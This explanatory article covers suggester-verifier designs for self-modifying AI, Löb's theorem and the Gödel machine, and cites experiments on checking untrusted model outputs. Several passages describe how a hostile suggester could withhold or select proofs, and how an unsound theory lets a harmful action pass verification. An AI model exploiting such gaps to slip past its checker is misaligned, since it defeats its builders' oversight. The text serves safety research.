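# Suggester-verifier architectures for safe self-modification

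## Background: proof, truth and a theory's trust in itself

A suggester-verifier architecture is a design for an artificial agent that may rewrite its own program or build other agents. It splits the agent into two components. The suggester searches for good actions, and it can be as clever and opaque as its builders like because nobody has to trust it. The verifier is small and simple, and it allows an action only if the suggester supplies a formal proof that the action meets a condition the builders fixed in advance.

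The design relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a good plan, or a proof about one, can take insight, luck and a lot of computation. Checking a proof takes none of these, because a short program can compare each step with a list of permitted moves. A bad suggester can waste time, but however ingenious it is, it cannot get an invalid proof past a correct checker. Only the checker needs to be trusted, provided that a proof that passes really does establish its conclusion. That depends on the proof's axioms, which is why most of the theory of these agents is mathematical logic.

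### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists used this division of labour long before anyone proposed it for self-modifying agents. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces the pattern to LCF, a system for building proofs by machine that Robin Milner described in 1972. Any amount of untrusted code may search for a proof, but the result counts only if a small core accepts it. In LCF and its descendant Isabelle, the programming language enforces this rule, since a program can create an object of the type "theorem" only by calling the functions that carry out the rules of inference. In Lean and Rocq, two later proof assistants, the search procedure must produce a complete proof object, which a trusted kernel then checks.

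In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software from untrusted sources. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the host computer's safety rules, and the host checks the proof before running the program. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how they found the proof.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied the check to the machine's own code. The Gödel machine is a theoretical problem solver that starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial code and its utility function (a numerical measure of success). It can rewrite any part of itself, and does so as soon as it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful.

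The name "suggester-verifier" appears in work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In a 2013 paper there, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle, which follows from a theorem of Martin Löb, to agents that build successors similar to themselves. A year later, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares set out the two-part design under that name and noted its close resemblance to a Gödel machine. In December 2014, MIRI's *New report* announced a follow-up in which Soares extended their result to environments described by causal graphs, which are networks of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect.

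Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal proof is a poor tool for reasoning about an agent's physical surroundings, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code, which a self-modifying agent has to judge when it considers a new version of itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, add that engineers already use formal logic where they need extreme reliability, as with autopilot software. An agent might do most of its thinking by looser methods and keep something like proof for its most dangerous decisions. The suggester has also become more realistic since then. Amin points to language models that can propose a change to a system together with a proof about it, while only the mechanical checker needs to be trustworthy.

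### Theories, proofs and truth

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference. A program must be able to decide whether any given sentence is an axiom and whether any given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and the last sentence is a theorem. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "the theory T proves the sentence φ".

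Two theories come up often. Peano arithmetic, or PA, has axioms for adding one, for addition, for multiplication and for induction. Induction says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether any given sentence is one of them. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is far stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics.

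Finding a proof is harder than checking one in a precise sense. A program can list the proofs of T one by one, so it will eventually reach a proof of φ if one exists. But if T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, no program can decide for every φ whether a proof exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* derives this using the same techniques that prove the incompleteness theorems. A search that has found no proof so far may be about to find one, or may run for ever.

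Provability is relative to a theory. Any sentence is provable in some theory, because one can adopt it as an axiom. But a sentence of arithmetic is true if the natural numbers are as it describes them, whichever axioms one chooses. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that every consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, meaning that it proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Since one of the two is true, there are truths the theory doesn't prove.

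A theory T is consistent if there is no sentence φ such that T proves both φ and its negation, ¬φ. Because every sentence follows from a contradiction, this is equivalent to T not proving "0 = 1". T is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because "0 = 1" is false, but a consistent theory may be unsound, since it can prove false sentences without proving a contradiction.

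### Writing "T proves φ" inside T

Soundness and consistency are facts about T that are ordinarily stated in English, but Gödel found a way to express many such facts in the language of arithmetic. A mechanical scheme assigns a code number to every sentence and every proof. "This is a proof of φ in T" is then a relation between two numbers, and arithmetic can express it because a program can check it. The notation □φ, read "box φ", abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of φ in T". When two theories are involved, a subscript on the box shows which theory's proofs are meant.

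T ⊢ φ and □φ are easy to confuse. T ⊢ φ is a statement about T, made from outside T. □φ is a sentence in T's own language, which T may prove, refute or leave undecided. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* cautions that although φ looks like a part of □φ, □φ contains only the numeral for φ's code.

With the box one can try to write "T is sound" in the language of T. A single sentence will not do, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of such a language defines truth for the language itself. The nearest substitute is an infinite family of sentences, one for every φ:

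□φ → φ

The reflection schema for a theory T is the family of all sentences of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". One can restrict the schema to sentences φ of a particular form, such as those that attribute a checkable property to every number. When writers on the subject say that a theory "trusts" its own proofs, they mean only that it proves instances of this schema.

The schema looks harmless, since anyone who accepts the axioms of T presumably accepts what follows from them. But consider the instance in which φ is "0 = 1":

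□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1

T already proves that 0 is not 1. Together with the instance above, this implies ¬□(0 = 1), which means that T has no proof of "0 = 1" and is therefore consistent. Fallenstein and Soares observe that a theory would prove its own consistency if it proved the whole schema for its own proofs.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

By Gödel's second theorem, if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic (PA has more than enough), then T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), the formula for its own consistency. T therefore does not prove every instance of its own reflection schema.

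Gödel's theorem gives no reason to doubt that T is consistent, and it does not rule out proving T's consistency by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. A proof within T would have offered little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem's more serious consequence concerns the relative strength of theories. If ZFC cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, then no weaker theory can either. Adding the consistency of ZFC to ZFC as a new axiom produces a new theory, to which Gödel's theorem also applies. This step can be repeated indefinitely without reaching a theory that proves its own consistency.

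The theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound, namely PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, even though its new axiom is false. The enlarged theory even proves its own inconsistency, since any contradiction derivable in PA would also be derivable in it. A guarantee that a theory is consistent is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that its theorems are true.

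### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem shows that T cannot prove at least one instance of the reflection schema. It does not show whether the unprovable instances are limited to the one for "0 = 1" and a few similar cases. If they were, one could drop those and keep the rest.

The answer came from an apparently idle puzzle. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability, a counterpart to the sentence in Gödel's proof, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. Is Henkin's sentence provable? Löb showed in 1955 that it is, and the argument gave a far more general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out alongside the history. (Löb credited the general form to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.)

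Löb's theorem: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for any ψ. So T proves the instance of its reflection schema for φ exactly when it proves φ itself, and the instance then adds nothing.

The proof needs three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. They hold for PA, ZFC and any similar theory, given the ordinary definition of □.

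- D1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Given an actual proof of φ, T can reproduce the calculation that checks it, and so proves that a proof exists.
- D2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Put a proof of "if φ then ψ" next to a proof of φ, add ψ as a last line, and the result is a proof of ψ. T can establish that this always works.
- D3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The reasoning behind D1 can itself take place inside T: T proves that if φ has a proof, then "φ has a proof" has one too. This is the laborious condition to establish, and takes about a dozen pages for PA.

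One more tool is necessary. Gödel's diagonal lemma provides, for any property that the language can express, a sentence S that T proves equivalent to the statement that S's own code number has the property. Choose the property so that

T ⊢ S ↔ (□S → φ).

Informally, S amounts to "if S is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The proof runs as follows.

1. T ⊢ S → (□S → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
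2. T ⊢ □(S → (□S → φ)), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □S → □(□S → φ), by D2.
4. T ⊢ □S → (□□S → □φ), by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ □S → □□S, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □S → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that T ⊢ □φ → φ.
8. T ⊢ S, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence.
9. T ⊢ □S, by D1.
10. T ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof doesn't use the supposition until line 7. The earlier lines hold for any φ, true or false, so T needs only one instance of reflection to prove φ.

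*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares the argument to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and assume that it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is just what the sentence states. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. In ordinary language this is a paradox. Löb's proof has the same structure, with "provable" in place of "true", but it is not a paradox, because φ does not automatically follow from "φ is provable" the way it follows from "φ is true". The supposition □φ → φ allows that step for one sentence, and the conclusion then follows.

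The result depends, in a sense, on how one defines provability. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code number. For a consistent theory, this variant yields the same theorems as the ordinary definition, yet T can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. The variant makes it trivial that "0 = 1" does not count as provable, since T has a proof of its negation, but this does not show that T is free of contradictions. The variant also does not satisfy all three derivability conditions, so one can no longer rely on it when combining proofs.

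Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If T proved ¬□(0 = 1), it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would prove "0 = 1". Löb's theorem also applies to sentences that are not contradictions. Goodstein's theorem states that every sequence of numbers built by a certain rule eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods stronger than PA, and PA itself does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA does not even prove the conditional "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then every such sequence reaches 0". The conditional is nevertheless true, since its first half is false.

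A logician who believes that PA is sound can assert all these conditionals from outside PA. A second theory can do so too, since adding the reflection schema for a sound theory T to T as new axioms gives another sound theory, stronger than T. But a theory of this kind cannot consistently assert its own reflection schema. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the diagonal lemma lets one write down an extension of ZFC whose axioms include the reflection schema for that very extension. By Löb's theorem, this extension proves every φ in its language, including "0 = 1".

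## The suggester, the verifier and the fallback policy

Fallenstein and Soares define the architecture in a simple model where the agent makes one observation and then takes one action. O is the finite set of possible observations, and A is the finite set of possible actions. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation, so it fully describes how the agent behaves.

A single step is enough to study self-modification because an action in this model determines both what the agent does to the world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's internal state afterwards, including its program. Rewriting its program is therefore one of the agent's possible actions, and so is leaving the program unchanged.

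The value of taking action a after observing o is its expected utility, EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1. This is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the environment is a causal graph, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) defines EU(o, a) as the expected utility given the observation o and an intervention that sets the agent's action to a.

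The agent needs only a definition of the function EU in the language of a theory T, such as ZFC, and never has to compute it. A definition can specify a number that nobody could calculate in practice, and a proof can compare two such numbers without calculating either. Suppose that two delivery plans have the same chance of success, that one always burns less fuel, and that utility falls as fuel use rises. One can then prove that the plan that burns less fuel has the higher expected utility, without knowing how likely either plan is to succeed.

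The agent has three working parts:

- The fallback policy f is a program that picks a default action f(o) for every observation o.
- The suggester σ is a program that takes the observation o and returns either an error or a pair (a, p), where a is an action and p is supposed to be a proof about it.
- The verifier checks whether p is a valid proof in T of the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

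A target theorem is the statement that a proof must establish about an action before the verifier accepts it. Here it states that the action is at least as good as the default, though a builder could choose a different condition. Fallenstein and Soares write sv_T(EU, σ, f) for the resulting policy. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, give three lines of pseudocode for it, which expand to the following:

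```
sv_T(EU, σ, f), on observation o:

    d ← f(o)
    r ← σ(o)
    if r is an error:
        take action d
    else, r is a pair (a, p):
        if p is a valid proof in T of "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d)":
            take action a
        else:
            take action d
```

No line of the code evaluates EU, which appears only inside the quotation marks as part of a sentence. The verifier must construct that sentence itself from the actual observation, the proposed action and its own definition of EU. If the suggester supplied the sentence, it could submit a valid proof of something irrelevant.

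The inequality is not strict, so a suggester that finds nothing better can return the default action with a trivial proof. The target theorem also does not require the action to be the best one available. Soares calls such agents "meliorizing" because they try to improve on a default.

### Why the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy

For every observation o, the agent's action is guaranteed to have an expected utility of at least EU(o, f(o)). The argument for this has four steps.

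1. The agent takes either the default action f(o) or an action a whose proof passed the check. The program has no other way to finish.
2. If it takes f(o), the two expected utilities are the same number, so the guarantee holds.
3. If it takes a, then T ⊢ EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), because a correct checker passes only valid proofs.
4. T is sound, so what it proves is true. Therefore EU(o, a) really is at least EU(o, f(o)).

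Only step 4 uses the soundness of T. The earlier steps show only that T proves the inequality.

Consistency would not be enough. Take the theory from the previous section, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Suppose the default action is worth 0.5, and the definition of EU gives action a the value 1 if PA is inconsistent and 0 if it is not. The theory proves that a is worth 1, so the verifier accepts a, and the agent gives up 0.5 for an action worth 0. The loss comes entirely from the false axiom, since the theory is consistent, the proof is valid and the checker has made no mistake.

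The guarantee holds separately for each observation, so it requires no estimate of how likely the observations are. But it only concerns expected utility, so an action that is better on average can still turn out worse in a particular case. It also depends on how EU defines expected utility, which may not capture what the builders wanted.

### What the suggester contributes

None of the four steps depends on how the suggester works, so they hold whether the suggester is brilliant, produces random symbols, or was designed to do harm.

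The model treats the suggester σ as a function from observations to outputs, which assumes that the suggester always returns something and affects the world only through what it returns. On a real computer, the builders would have to enforce both assumptions, for instance by setting a time limit and isolating the suggester's process from everything but the verifier. These restrictions apply to the machinery around the suggester and do not require it to be honest or competent.

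In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a programme for controlling very capable AI on this independence. They would require even an inscrutable system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. They add that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. This is true for proofs in a sound theory, which is the assumption in step 4.

The suggester's skill determines how much the agent improves on its fallback policy. The suggester has to find an action better than f(o) and then find a proof that it is better, which may be harder. If the suggester always fails, the agent behaves exactly like its fallback policy.

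Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, prove a general result about systems in which one program proposes candidates and another checks them. Any candidate that passes is a correct solution, regardless of its source. A better proposer finds more solutions within a given budget of attempts. But if no program can decide which problems have a solution, any computable proposer with a computable budget will fail on infinitely many solvable problems. Provability in T is a problem of this kind, but the suggester-verifier agent never has to conclude from a failed search that no proof exists, because it takes the default action whenever the search fails.

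In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested a similar division of labour in control problems. An untrusted source drafts several control actions ahead, and a trusted program checks each against hard constraints. If no part of the draft is acceptable, a slower trusted solver supplies the next action. In a household battery task, a language model with 12 billion parameters broke the constraints in 98% of episodes when the controller carried out its drafts unchecked. With the check in place, the controller carried out no violations, even when an adversary that knew the whole mechanism wrote the drafts. In the adversarial case, however, the controller had to call the solver at every step and saved no time.

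In a larger task of scheduling power stations, drafts from a model with 8 billion parameters made the controller 2.96 times as fast, at a cost 2.1% above that of using the solver throughout. These experiments show that a system can get useful work from a suggester that would be unsafe on its own. The safety check is a direct calculation on a model of the equipment, so the experiments do not show that a suggester could find proofs about expected utility.

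### An example with three actions

Suppose that, on some observation, the default action is worth 0.5 and three other actions are available. Action A is worth 0.7, and the suggester has a valid proof that A is at least as good as the default. Action B is worth 0.9, but the suggester has found no proof. Action C is worth 0.2, and the suggester has a proof with a mistake in it. These numbers are the true values of EU, which the agent does not know.

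| The suggester returns | Result of the check | The agent takes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with its proof | Valid | A | 0.7 |
| An error, for want of a proof about B | Nothing to check | Default action | 0.5 |
| C with its faulty proof | Invalid | Default action | 0.5 |

For C, the target theorem amounts to 0.2 ≥ 0.5, which is false. A sound theory has no proof of it, so any supposed proof contains an error. The verifier rejects C because of that error, not because C is a bad action. It would also reject A if the suggester attached a faulty proof to it.

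With B, the agent gives up 0.4 because it lacks a proof. The search may have missed a proof, or the inequality may be true but not provable in T, and the agent behaves the same way in either case. The agent loses some utility when it rejects a good action, but accepting a bad one would break the guarantee. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, makes the same choice in a system that uses an automated solver. Each answer comes with a certificate, a proof-like record, and the system accepts the answer only if a verified program has checked the certificate. The checker may reject a correct certificate, which Philipp says "costs coverage, never soundness".

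The suggester submits only one pair on each observation, so its choice of what to submit also matters. If it has the proof about A but submits B without a proof, the agent gets 0.5 instead of 0.7. A hostile suggester could hold back A, and if several actions had valid proofs, it could pick whichever suited it. The agent is guaranteed only a minimum, and anything above that depends on the suggester.

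### What a "do nothing" fallback secures

Nobody knows how to write a fallback policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, so Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting with "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The agent then acts only when it has a proof that acting is at least as good, in expectation, as not acting. They relate this design to Ben Goertzel's description of a safe general AI as "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to provide the benefit, and the verifier and fallback policy are meant to prevent the destruction.

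How much protection this gives depends on how good it is to do nothing. Inaction is probably harmless for a program that does not yet control anything, but it may be the worst option for one that is flying an aircraft, and a guarantee of doing no worse then protects very little. Zhou and colleagues also assume a safe default rather than proving that one exists. Their proof of safety depends on the assumption that the trusted solver can return an acceptable action in every state the system can reach.

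The fallback also doesn't rule out dangerous actions. Suppose doing nothing gives a utility of 0.5 for certain, while some action gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The action's expected utility is 0.8, so the verifier accepts it if there is a proof, even though it has a one in five chance of the worst possible result. Whether the agent takes such risks depends on how the utility function weighs disasters against benefits.

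"Do nothing" is also an incomplete instruction, because an action in this model includes the program that the agent runs next. The agent could shut down permanently, or stay idle for one step and then continue as before. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine fits the second reading, since Fallenstein and Soares describe it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy leaves a suggester-verifier agent in place. The value of doing nothing then includes the value of everything the agent left in place may later do, which makes the target theorem much harder to prove.

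### Choosing the proposal with the highest estimate

A more familiar kind of agent also has one component that proposes actions, but its second component estimates each action's value, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This agent has the advantage of needing no proofs. With accurate estimates, it would choose B in the example and get 0.9, while the suggester-verifier agent gets at most 0.7.

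If its estimates are inaccurate, it has no guaranteed minimum. For example, if it overestimates C at 0.95, it takes C and gets only 0.2. Such mistakes are more common than the average error would suggest, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that is too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that even a model that is very accurate on its training data can mislead, because the search for the best option can exploit its remaining errors.

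*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in a simple form of self-modification. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the system kept a rewrite if it scored better than the current version on a fixed set of test items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was often a real improvement. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace, depending on the setting. With 16 test items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on questions not used for selection. With 256 items, the gap fell to 1 to 5 points.

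More proposals make the overestimate worse. In Hu and Tang's statistical model, with the other quantities held fixed, the best of 16 candidates overstates its advantage by about 1.7 times as much as the best of 4. The suggester-verifier agent does not have this problem, because an action that is worse than the default has no valid proof, however many candidates the suggester considers.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

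In another common arrangement, a language model answers a question and then judges whether its own answer is right. This also separates proposing from checking, but the same system does both, with the same weaknesses. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. This is probably because checking the answer was hardly easier than answering the original question. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

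Mathematics shows a similar gap. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models attempt 86 problems from AIME, an American competition, eight times each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct final answer for only 41.9%.

Self-checking can be improved. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training in verification makes even small models much more accurate judges of their own solutions. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how a model can catch its own mistakes without retraining if the check gives it something new to work with, such as several conflicting attempts or a source to look up. Mistakes can still go unnoticed when no check covers the incorrect claim.

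These results concern average performance, but a guarantee against an untrusted suggester has to cover the worst case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that a model used as the checker must have a limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the other side adopts. A good record on ordinary answers does not establish such a limit, because a suggester can look for answers that the checker gets wrong. A correct proof checker never passes an invalid proof, whatever the suggester's strategy.

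The two kinds of checker also need different levels of ability. When Jain used a second model to choose among the answers, a stronger model's choices scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the first model's own, and a weaker model's scored 2.3 points lower. A proof checker can be far less capable than the suggester because it doesn't have to judge whether the action is good.

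## What the accepted proof must say

The target theorem in the previous section compares an action with the agent's default. Builders could instead require, for example, a proof that the action reaches a fixed goal, or that acting now is better than continuing to search for a better action. They could also put conditions on a successor's theory, such as that it prove nothing new in the old theory's language. The verifier would still only have to check a proof of a given sentence, but the agent's behaviour can change a great deal.

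### Reaching a goal or a threshold

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, begin with an agent that has a goal G, which an outcome either satisfies or does not. The agent takes an action a only if it has a proof of

a → G

which means that if the agent takes action a, the outcome satisfies G. Where outcomes are uncertain, or can be better and worse, builders can set a minimum expected utility θ and require a proof of

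EU(o, a) ≥ θ

The goal condition corresponds to a threshold of θ = 1, for a utility function that is 1 when the outcome satisfies G and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, the default action is worth 0.5 and actions A, B and C are worth 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.8, A now fails because a sound theory does not prove that 0.7 ≥ 0.8. B meets the threshold, but the suggester still has no proof about it. C fails as before. The default action also fails, so the rule permits no action.

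A low threshold causes the opposite problem. Because the threshold doesn't depend on the default's value, an agent with θ = 0.1 may take C if the suggester can prove that C is worth at least 0.1, even though the default is worth more than twice as much as C.

A threshold agent needs a proof that puts a lower bound on a plan's value, and therefore on its chance of success. It can't use the earlier proof, which showed that one delivery plan is better than another without estimating either plan's chance of success.

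### When no action passes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff handle this case by weakening the condition to a → (N ∨ G), where N means that nothing of importance happens. An agent with no proof about any action can then stay idle without breaking its rule. In the example, if the default action counts as inaction, the agent takes it and gets 0.5.

The exemption for inaction solves less when one agent builds another. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine M₁ that has no such exemption and may act only on a proof that its action achieves G. Before M₁ can switch on a second machine, M₂, which follows the same rule, it must prove that doing so achieves G. Even if M₁ can rely on M₂'s proofs, it can conclude from the rule only that any action M₂ takes will achieve G. M₂ might never find a proof, and then it would never act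 and G would never come about. M₁ therefore needs the further premise that M₂ will act.

Weaver mentions two ways to secure this premise. If the builders know a brute-force method of achieving G, M₂ can look for an efficient method and use brute force if it finds none. Otherwise, the builders can redefine G to also accept an exhaustive search that finds no way to achieve the original goal.

The new definition makes M₂ easier to approve because M₁ now has to prove only that M₂ will either achieve the original goal or complete a failed search. The value of this weaker guarantee depends on the search. An unlimited proof search may never end, so the builders have to set a maximum proof length. If they set it low, M₂ can meet the new goal by missing every useful proof. If they set it high, the search may be impossible to finish, since there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, and most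 interesting proofs are much longer. And if the builders accept any failed search, exhaustive or not, a suggester that immediately gives up meets the condition, which is then hardly different from the exemption for inaction.

### Doing at least as well as the fallback

Fallenstein and Soares chose the condition EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). Unlike a threshold, it always permits the default action, f(o), and the builders don't have to guess in advance how much utility the agent can achieve.

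But this "meliorizing" agent can settle for too little. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the example of an agent whose task is to save humanity from an asteroid and whose default is to do nothing. The first improvement it finds is to save a thousand people and then shut down. This is better than doing nothing, so the agent does it and loses the chance to save billions.

Neither condition makes an agent choose well among the actions that pass. In another of their examples, scaled down here, an agent has a threshold of 2 and knows of an action that guarantees 10. It may instead choose a lottery with a 30% chance of 10, a 60% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of −10, because the lottery's expected value, 3 − 1 = 2, meets the threshold. A meliorizing agent whose default is worth 0 may choose this lottery too.

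One could avoid both problems by requiring a proof that no available action is better. In the three-action example, this would rule out A, and the agent would return to its default until it had a proof about B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard perfect maximization as impossible in all but the most trivial situations. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) does study agents that maximize expected utility, but these agents do not have to prove that their actions meet a criterion.

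### Doing better than further search

The Gödel machine has a subtler way to avoid settling for too little. It compares a proposed change with what it would achieve if it rejected the change and went on searching. In simplified notation, it needs a proof of

U(switch now) > U(keep searching)

In the asteroid example, the agent would need a proof that saving a thousand people and shutting down is better than searching longer. If further search would find a plan that saves everyone in time, that statement is false, so a sound theory does not prove it.

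To apply the condition to the three actions, suppose that the machine follows its default while it searches and that any switch is final. If further search would find nothing, continuing is worth 0.5 and switching to A is worth 0.7, so the statement for A is true. Suppose instead that the machine would soon find the proof it needs to switch to B, after a delay that lowers the value by 0.05. Continuing is then worth 0.85, which is more than switching to A, so the statement for A is false.

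| What the proof must show | A (0.7) | B (0.9) | C (0.2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth at least 0.8 | False | True, no proof | False | Default, 0.5 |
| At least as good as the default | True, with a proof | True, no proof | False | A, 0.7 |
| Better than further search, if search would find nothing | True, but needs a new proof | True, no proof | False | A, 0.7, with the new proof; otherwise default, 0.5 |
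| Better than further search, if search would soon find a proof about B | False | True, with a proof after the delay | False | B, 0.85 |

The Gödel machine does best when waiting is worthwhile. It does not have to predict that it will find B, because a sound theory has no proof that A is better than waiting. When waiting is not worthwhile, the machine may do worse than the meliorizing agent, because it needs a proof that compares A with everything it might do later, and the suggester's existing proof compares A only with the default action.

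### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber describes a machine with a single life of discrete time steps, whose hardware performs one elementary operation at each step. Its memory contains its program p, which initially has two parts. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to p, including changes to the proof searcher itself.

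The builders also give the machine a theory T. Its axioms describe how the hardware changes the memory at each step, what rewards and costs the machine receives, what the builders know about the environment, and what the memory contains at the start. Further axioms cover arithmetic and probability, and define the utility function. A typical choice is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

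u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(L) | s, Env]

Here, s is the state of the memory at the current time t, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and L is the last step of the machine's life. The program p can include a complete description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own text.

A self-rewrite happens as follows.

1. The proof searcher runs a proof technique, which is a program that writes a candidate program, called switchprog, and a proof.
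2. The technique can extend the proof only through a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. If the rule does not apply, the machine stops the technique. This prevents invalid steps in the same way as LCF does.
3. An instruction called check() examines the last line of the proof. It looks for a target theorem, which states that at a given time t₁, u will be higher if the machine sets a particular bit of memory, the switchbit, to 1 than if it leaves the bit at 0.
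4. If check() finds such a theorem and there is still time before t₁, it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog.
5. Switchprog may then overwrite any part of the memory, including the problem solver and the proof searcher, except for parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

The theorem has to name a future time because the machine's state keeps changing while the proof searcher works. Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds a theorem recording what was there at a particular time, so proofs can use the machine's observed inputs as well as its axioms.

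In suggester-verifier terms, the proof techniques are the suggester. The proof-building instructions and check() are the verifier.

The initial searcher divides its time among the techniques in proportion to their fixed probabilities, which are usually higher for shorter techniques. If a technique with probability P finds a proof in n steps, the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of n/P steps. Because 1/P does not depend on how hard the problem is, Schmidhuber can call the search asymptotically optimal. But 1/P can be enormous. It is about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit technique with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The machine is meant to reduce such factors by rewriting the searcher.

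### Why every rewrite is "globally optimal"

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a Gödel machine is not likely to get stuck with a mediocre improvement by adopting the first one it finds. Whenever it switches because it has proved a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

1. At time t₁ the machine either runs the current switchprog or continues to run p.
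2. If it continues to run p, it keeps searching, and it will adopt any later switchprog for which it finds a proof in time. The utility of continuing therefore already includes the benefit of every rewrite that the machine would make later.
3. The target theorem states that switching now has higher utility than continuing.
4. If the theorem is true, switching now is better than waiting for any of those later rewrites.

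The same reasoning covers later changes to the machine's way of improving itself. A proof that a rewrite is useful must account for all the further rewrites it would make possible. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine doesn't need a separate mechanism to improve the improver, and another to improve that mechanism.

"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it may seem. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would go on to find, so a far better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. Optimality also depends on the given utility function. If a task rewards endlessly repeating one simple action, the optimal rewrite may delete the proof searcher. The theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine makes, so it holds trivially for a machine that never finds a proof and never changes.

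Step 4 also requires that T prove only true target theorems. Schmidhuber assumes that T is consistent, which is enough if a finite calculation could settle the comparison. In that case, T disproves any false comparison, so it cannot also prove it if T is consistent. In other cases, as with the suggester-verifier agent, consistency is not enough, and the theorem requires T to be sound, which includes having true axioms about the environment.

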